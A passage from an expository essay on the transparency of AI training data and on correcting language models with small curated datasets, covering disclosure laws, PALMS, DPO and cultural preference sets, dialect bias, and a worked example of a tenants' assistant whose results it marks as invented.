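The topics are not very demanding. A developer must disclose whether the data includes personal information, but not how much or what kind, and for a web-scale corpus the answer will almost always be yes. No topic explicitly covers which languages, countries or groups of people the data represents. The law asks for a "high-level summary" without defining "high-level" and has no enforcement mechanism of its own, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). The state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

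xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law three days before it took effect. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarises the arguments. xAI objects that the law compels it to speak and could expose trade secrets, since even a partial list of sources might help its rivals. California replies that it wants only general facts about a product, which help people compare systems and judge their likely biases. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard the company's challenge to that decision on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, so the duty remains in force.

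The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission began enforcing this part of the Act in August 2026.

#### What companies have disclosed

The disclosures so far are brief. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad categories: public internet material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's disclosure is similarly general. An illustrator can't find out from either one whether a model learned from a particular drawing.

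Lawsuits can force developers to disclose more detail, but it isn't always reliable. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me". Such lawsuits also give developers a reason to disclose as little as possible.

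Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, criticises the disclosures as vague but doubts that more detailed ones would be enough. A list of contents doesn't show why a developer included something or how anyone could challenge the choice. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these select pages. Orr adds that dataset documentation, written after the fact, tends to make a messy series of decisions look orderly, which hides the points at which someone could have decided differently.

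He is right that outsiders need the reasons behind a dataset, but they also need access to the data, or at least to a large random sample of it. If LAION had published how it chose its filter words, a child-safety expert might have spotted the weakness before the release. But that explanation would not have shown which images were illegal. Thiel needed the links and the scores, and Hong and colleagues needed the pictures.

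#### Rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or medical diagnosis. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and developers must examine it for bias. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

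A company that fine-tunes another developer's model for hiring can examine its own few thousand examples for these qualities. But it would depend on the developer's summary to judge the web-scale data used to train the original model, and a list of categories like OpenAI's gives it almost nothing to examine.

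## Training on web-scale data and correcting it with small curated sets

Most developers of language models pretrain on a web-scale corpus for general ability, then use much smaller curated datasets to adjust the model's behaviour and to measure it separately for each group. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can't fix the web-scale data, but it can still change the model's behaviour this way. People can read every item in the small datasets, so using both kinds of data seems to offer the benefits of each. Critics doubt that training on the curated data removes what the model learned in pretraining.

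### Eighty answers for GPT-3

Early attempts at correction used a lot of text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) continued the pretraining of GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents chosen for low toxicity. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison changed the behaviour of the much larger GPT-3 with 80 written answers.

Researchers at OpenAI began by choosing eight sensitive topics, such as health, injustice and terrorism. For each topic they wrote a position, guided by American law and international human rights law. They then wrote 80 questions, of which 70 covered broad subjects like history and technology. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", covered topics that the model had handled badly. A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words. The answers total at most 27,200 words, so one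 person can read the whole training set in an afternoon.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion weights on the 80 answers. They fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia to check whether any well-written text would have the same effect. Three people then rated answers to 40 test questions without knowing which model produced them. The models trained on the 80 answers matched the written positions better than the original and control models did, and the largest models improved most. Their answers also had lower toxicity scores, as measured by software, than the original models' answers, and the control models scored in between. The largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy on 12 of 18 ability tests and within 3% on the rest.

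The training set contained nothing similar to 34 of the 40 test questions. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that GPT-3 drew on suitable text from its pretraining. If so, the 80 answers mostly brought out behaviour it had already learned. They warn that the method may work badly for cultures that pretraining covers poorly.

The results for stereotypes were mixed. When asked to describe women, the original models favoured words like "Mom" and a slur, while the corrected ones favoured "Independent" but also "Tomboy". Some smaller corrected models still linked Muslims with terrorism. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) considers small targeted datasets promising but points out that PALMS takes costly human work and depends on the values of the engineers, writers and raters.

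### From written answers to preferences

Developers still fine-tune on written answers, but they now usually add comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the reward model. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected answer *y*<sup>−</sup>, it minimises

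$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability before this training, β controls how far the model may drift, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

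The formula doesn't record who preferred the answer. If Americans make most of the comparisons, the model learns what Americans prefer. PRISM, a preference dataset, has participants from 75 countries, but more than 40% of them come from the United States and Britain. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a newer dataset, Community Alignment, in which 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagree.

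Many popular datasets for this second stage contain little about any culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items and found cultural content in 65% of a web corpus, 12% of a set of written instructions, 18% of a preference set and under 1% of a set for training reasoning. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the study labelled whole web documents but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long document is more likely to mention a festival or a local dish. Still, the later datasets contain a lot of mathematics and science, where culture seldom comes up.

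### Small sets for different cultures

Several teams have tried to fill this gap. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) used native speakers' ratings of models' answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture to choose the best and worst answers for DPO. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn each person's responses to a values survey into realistic dilemmas with a preferred and a rejected answer. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) fine-tuned six models directly on survey responses. Sahu and colleagues tried to do it with less work by selecting the cultural items from a general fine-tuning dataset.

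| Study | Training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | About 2,900 questions with rated answers | Cultural quality up by 0.01 to 1.10 on a ten-point scale |
| Agarwal and colleagues | About 500,000 generated comparisons, based on 2,000 people in 20 countries | Distance from a country's values down by 16% to 28% in five countries |
| Zhang and colleagues | Responses from 280 people in 14 countries | Agreement with survey respondents up by 1.7 to 11.9 points |
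| Sahu and colleagues | 475,000 items selected by software | Two culture tests changed by +0.2 and −0.8 points; mathematics fell by 5 |

The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods, but it suggests that the source of the examples matters more than their number. Guo and colleagues also found that their ratings worked better than general preference datasets up to 17 times as large. When Agarwal and colleagues generated Indian examples from invented personas rather than survey responses, the improvement was 7% instead of 18%.

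Sahu and colleagues had more success when they kept the whole dataset and added labels for culture, place and subject. This raised accuracy on a test of social norms by eight points without reducing performance in mathematics.

Guo and colleagues conclude that models with a weak grasp of a culture hardly improve, which would fit Solaiman and Dennison's warning, but Guo and colleagues' scores only partly support this conclusion. Mistral-7B rose from 3.53 to 3.61 on Chinese culture, but another model started almost as low, at 3.78, and made the largest gain, to 4.88. With 150 test questions per culture, the smallest gains could also be due to chance.

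Agarwal and colleagues asked raters in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. The raters chose the corrected model's answer over the original's with a probability of 66%. The figure was above 70% in India and Japan but 58% in Brazil, where the preference was not statistically significant. These results probably overstate the everyday difference between the models, because the team used the 36 prompts on which the two models' scores had differed most.

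Reward models can also learn from several communities. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) weighted communities' preferences during training and improved results for minority groups by up to seven points across seven countries.

### When a better score means less variety

Besides measuring agreement with people, Zhang and colleagues had each model answer as people from different countries and calculated how much the answers differed. Real respondents scored 37.9, and the original models scored between 17.5 and 31.2. After fine-tuning, every model scored below 11, and one scored 0.5. The models had moved towards the most common answers and gave them more often than people do.

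A score for agreement can reward this. Suppose 60% of a country's people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and nothing in a person's description predicts which. A model that always says yes agrees with 60% of them. A model that says yes to a random 60% reproduces the country's range of opinion, but it agrees with only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. For any shares *p*<sub>k</sub>,

$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \max_k p_k$$

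so a developer who picks the model with the highest agreement will tend to pick one that erases minorities.

The problem also affects preference training. Agarwal and colleagues' five national models, trained with DPO, kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries they were meant to represent, while fine-tuning on written answers kept 30%. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) finds a related loss inside a small model from Meta. The model's internal activity clearly separated the answers that PRISM's participants chose from those they rejected before preference training, but hardly did so afterwards. Developers who want to serve several communities may therefore do better to start from the pretrained version than from the finished chatbot.

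Matching a country's average views can be unfair in another way. Some survey respondents said that men have more right to jobs than women, and PLURAL includes examples that defend this view. Training on such a dataset could make a model less fair to women even if it represents the country more accurately.

### Toxic text that makes correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that filtering toxic text before pretraining can make a model harder to correct afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

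Their explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has units, so it stores many of them in overlapping directions. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where *v*<sub>i</sub> is the direction that represents it, with length 1. If toxicity overlaps with an innocent concept, suppressing one damages the other. In a toy network, a rare pattern became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

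Li and colleagues studied steering more than any other correction. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it generates text. The table gives toxicity on the Toxigen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by the model's loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (loss 2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
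| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Fine-tuning on written answers | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| DPO | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

Without correction, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the same model became less than half as toxic as the one trained without 4chan, at almost the same loss. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The 4chan text helped only slightly with fine-tuning on written answers. Steering worked best with 10% 4chan text, while DPO did marginally better on Toxigen with 15%.

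This is good evidence that a cleaner corpus doesn't always give a less toxic model. The case for adding 4chan data to a large commercial model's training corpus is weaker, since nobody knows whether the best proportion would be the same. The study also provides little evidence about fairness between groups. Toxigen's prompts target 13 groups, but Li and colleagues report only one average, and the software they used to measure toxicity is known to often flag African American English as toxic. A corrected model could therefore score well partly by avoiding that dialect.

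### Better data at the end of pretraining

Developers can also switch to better data late in pretraining. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, a study mainly of why models do worse in one language than another. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on unfiltered French web text for 150,000 or 200,000 steps, then switched to the 10% of that text that a quality filter scored highest. After another 20,000 to 30,000 steps, it performed about as well as a model trained on filtered text from the start.

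Each step used about a million tokens, so catching up took 20 to 30 billion tokens. That is roughly 15% of a full run, a large saving for anyone who already has a pretrained model. This is far more text than PALMS used, but the Dutch part of the GPT-NL corpus, at 36 billion tokens, would be large enough. A licensed corpus that is too small for all of pretraining might therefore still be used for the last part.

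The test measured accuracy on science and common-sense questions translated from English, and the filter was trained on English examples to recognize good text. Filtered text might improve these scores without helping speakers of a regional variety of French at all.

### Prejudice that correction leaves behind

Later training may teach a model to avoid offensive statements while it goes on treating people differently. The founding experiment is by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, who tested 12 models. They showed a model a text in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up", and asked what its author was like. They then did the same with a Standard American English version, "I am so happy when I wake up". They never mentioned race. For any trait, the bias is the average over *n* pairs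 of texts,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(\text{trait} \mid \text{African American English}_i)}{p(\text{trait} \mid \text{Standard American English}_i)}$$

and a positive value means that the dialect makes the model more likely to assign the trait.

For three older families of models, the five adjectives most strongly linked with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the five strongest stereotypes about African Americans in surveys of Americans from 1933 and 1951. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback, gave only positive adjectives as their strongest associations when researchers asked about African Americans directly, but only negative ones when the dialect was the only clue to the speaker's race.

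Models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and chose the death penalty more often for hypothetical murderers whose statements were in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

This failure is unsurprising given how people give feedback. Raters can reject an answer that insults Black people, but a rater who sees a single job suggestion can't tell that the model would have suggested a better job if the applicant had written differently. Raters would have to compare the two suggestions to see the bias, and ordinary preference data rarely includes such pairs.

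Correcting a language model with a reward model may make it more biased against African American Language. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents reward models' biases against the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that accuracy falls by an average of 4% on texts in the dialect and that reward models steer conversations towards White Mainstream English.

Tests from 2026 still find dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested both open and closed models and found that side-by-side comparison increases the bias. Software that ranks applicants against each other could therefore be more biased than tests of one applicant at a time suggest. However, the paper measures stereotypes and leaves their effect on real decisions to later work. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, examined judgements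 about housing and added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias by both race and the prestige of the dialect, so a correction designed only for African American English could miss part of it.

Correction is still useful, because people do ask chatbots direct questions about race, and a decent answer is better than an insulting one. But the improvement can also be fragile. Li and colleagues cite research showing that preference training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic text without removing it, and that further fine-tuning can accidentally bring the toxic text back. Anyone who fine-tunes a corrected model needs to repeat the tests for bias.

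### Small sets as measuring instruments

Developers can learn a lot about a model by testing it on a few hundred carefully prepared examples, even though training on those examples alone could never have produced the model. A test set only has to estimate a few numbers, while a small training set has to change the model's answers to countless questions it doesn't contain.

Matched pairs make a small test more precise. Suppose 300 messages from tenants each exist in two dialects, and a model marks the urgent ones. It marks 36 as urgent only in the standard version and 12 only in the other, a gap of 8 percentage points. If *b* and *c* are those two counts and *n* is the number of pairs, the 95% margin of error is

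$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or 4.4 points. With 300 unrelated messages in each dialect, the margin would be nearly 8 points, and the same gap could almost be chance.

A test set can still mislead if its categories are too narrow. PALMS described people only as "he" or "she", so it could not show how the models treated anyone else. A toxicity test would have missed GPT-4's dialect prejudice, and a test of agreement alone would have missed the loss of variety in Zhang and colleagues' models.

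Leakage is another danger. If a share *l* of the test questions also appears in the training data and the model gets all of those right, a true accuracy of *a* becomes

$$l + (1-l)\,a$$

so with 15% leakage, 60% looks like 66%. Leakage doesn't require exact copies. Guo and colleagues took some of their questions from CulturalBench, an existing test, which therefore can't fairly measure models trained on CARE. The builders of another French corpus used questions from two benchmarks to choose web pages, and Seto and colleagues left those benchmarks out when they compared it with their own.

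Even if a test stays secret, its scores become less reliable when developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of three points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 5.6 points too high on average, by luck alone. Solaiman and Dennison avoided this by using one set of questions to improve their dataset and another to report results.

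### An assistant for tenants in Houston

Suppose a housing charity in Houston wants an assistant that answers tenants' written questions and marks urgent ones for staff. Many of the tenants write in African American English or Nigerian Pidgin.

The charity first builds a test from 400 past questions, used with the tenants' permission, and pays speakers of each variety to write versions that sound natural and keep the same facts. Staff use 100 questions during development and hold back the other 300. They try several open pretrained models on the 100 and choose the one with the highest score in its weakest variety, because later correction may not supply what pretraining left out. If even that model has learned little about Texas housing law, they continue its pretraining on statutes and tenants' guides, mixed with general text to preserve its other abilities.

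To build the correction set, housing advisers write two answers to each of 500 new questions, and speakers of all three varieties choose between them. The charity records which answer each speaker chose. A quarter of the examples present the same facts in two varieties, and the preferred answers treat both versions as equally urgent. After DPO, staff test the model on the locked questions. The results below are invented.

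| | Standard American English | African American English | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, before correction | 78% | 71% | 62% |
| Correct advice, after | 88% | 84% | 69% |
| Offensive replies, before | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Offensive replies, after | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Marked urgent, before | 41% | 33% | 30% |
| Marked urgent, after | 42% | 34% | 31% |

The advice improved for everyone and the offensive replies disappeared, but the gaps in urgency did not change, so a tenant with no heating would still be more likely to wait if she described the problem in Pidgin. A report covering only the advice and the offensive replies would look like a success.

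The charity can release the advice feature in the first two varieties and send questions in Pidgin to staff while it collects more Pidgin text. It should not let the model judge urgency, but the assistant could pick out facts, such as a court date or a child in the home, and a fixed rule could use them to set the priority. The model may also miss facts more often in one variety than another, so this approach needs its own test. The charity will have to collect new questions because the locked ones have now influenced the design.
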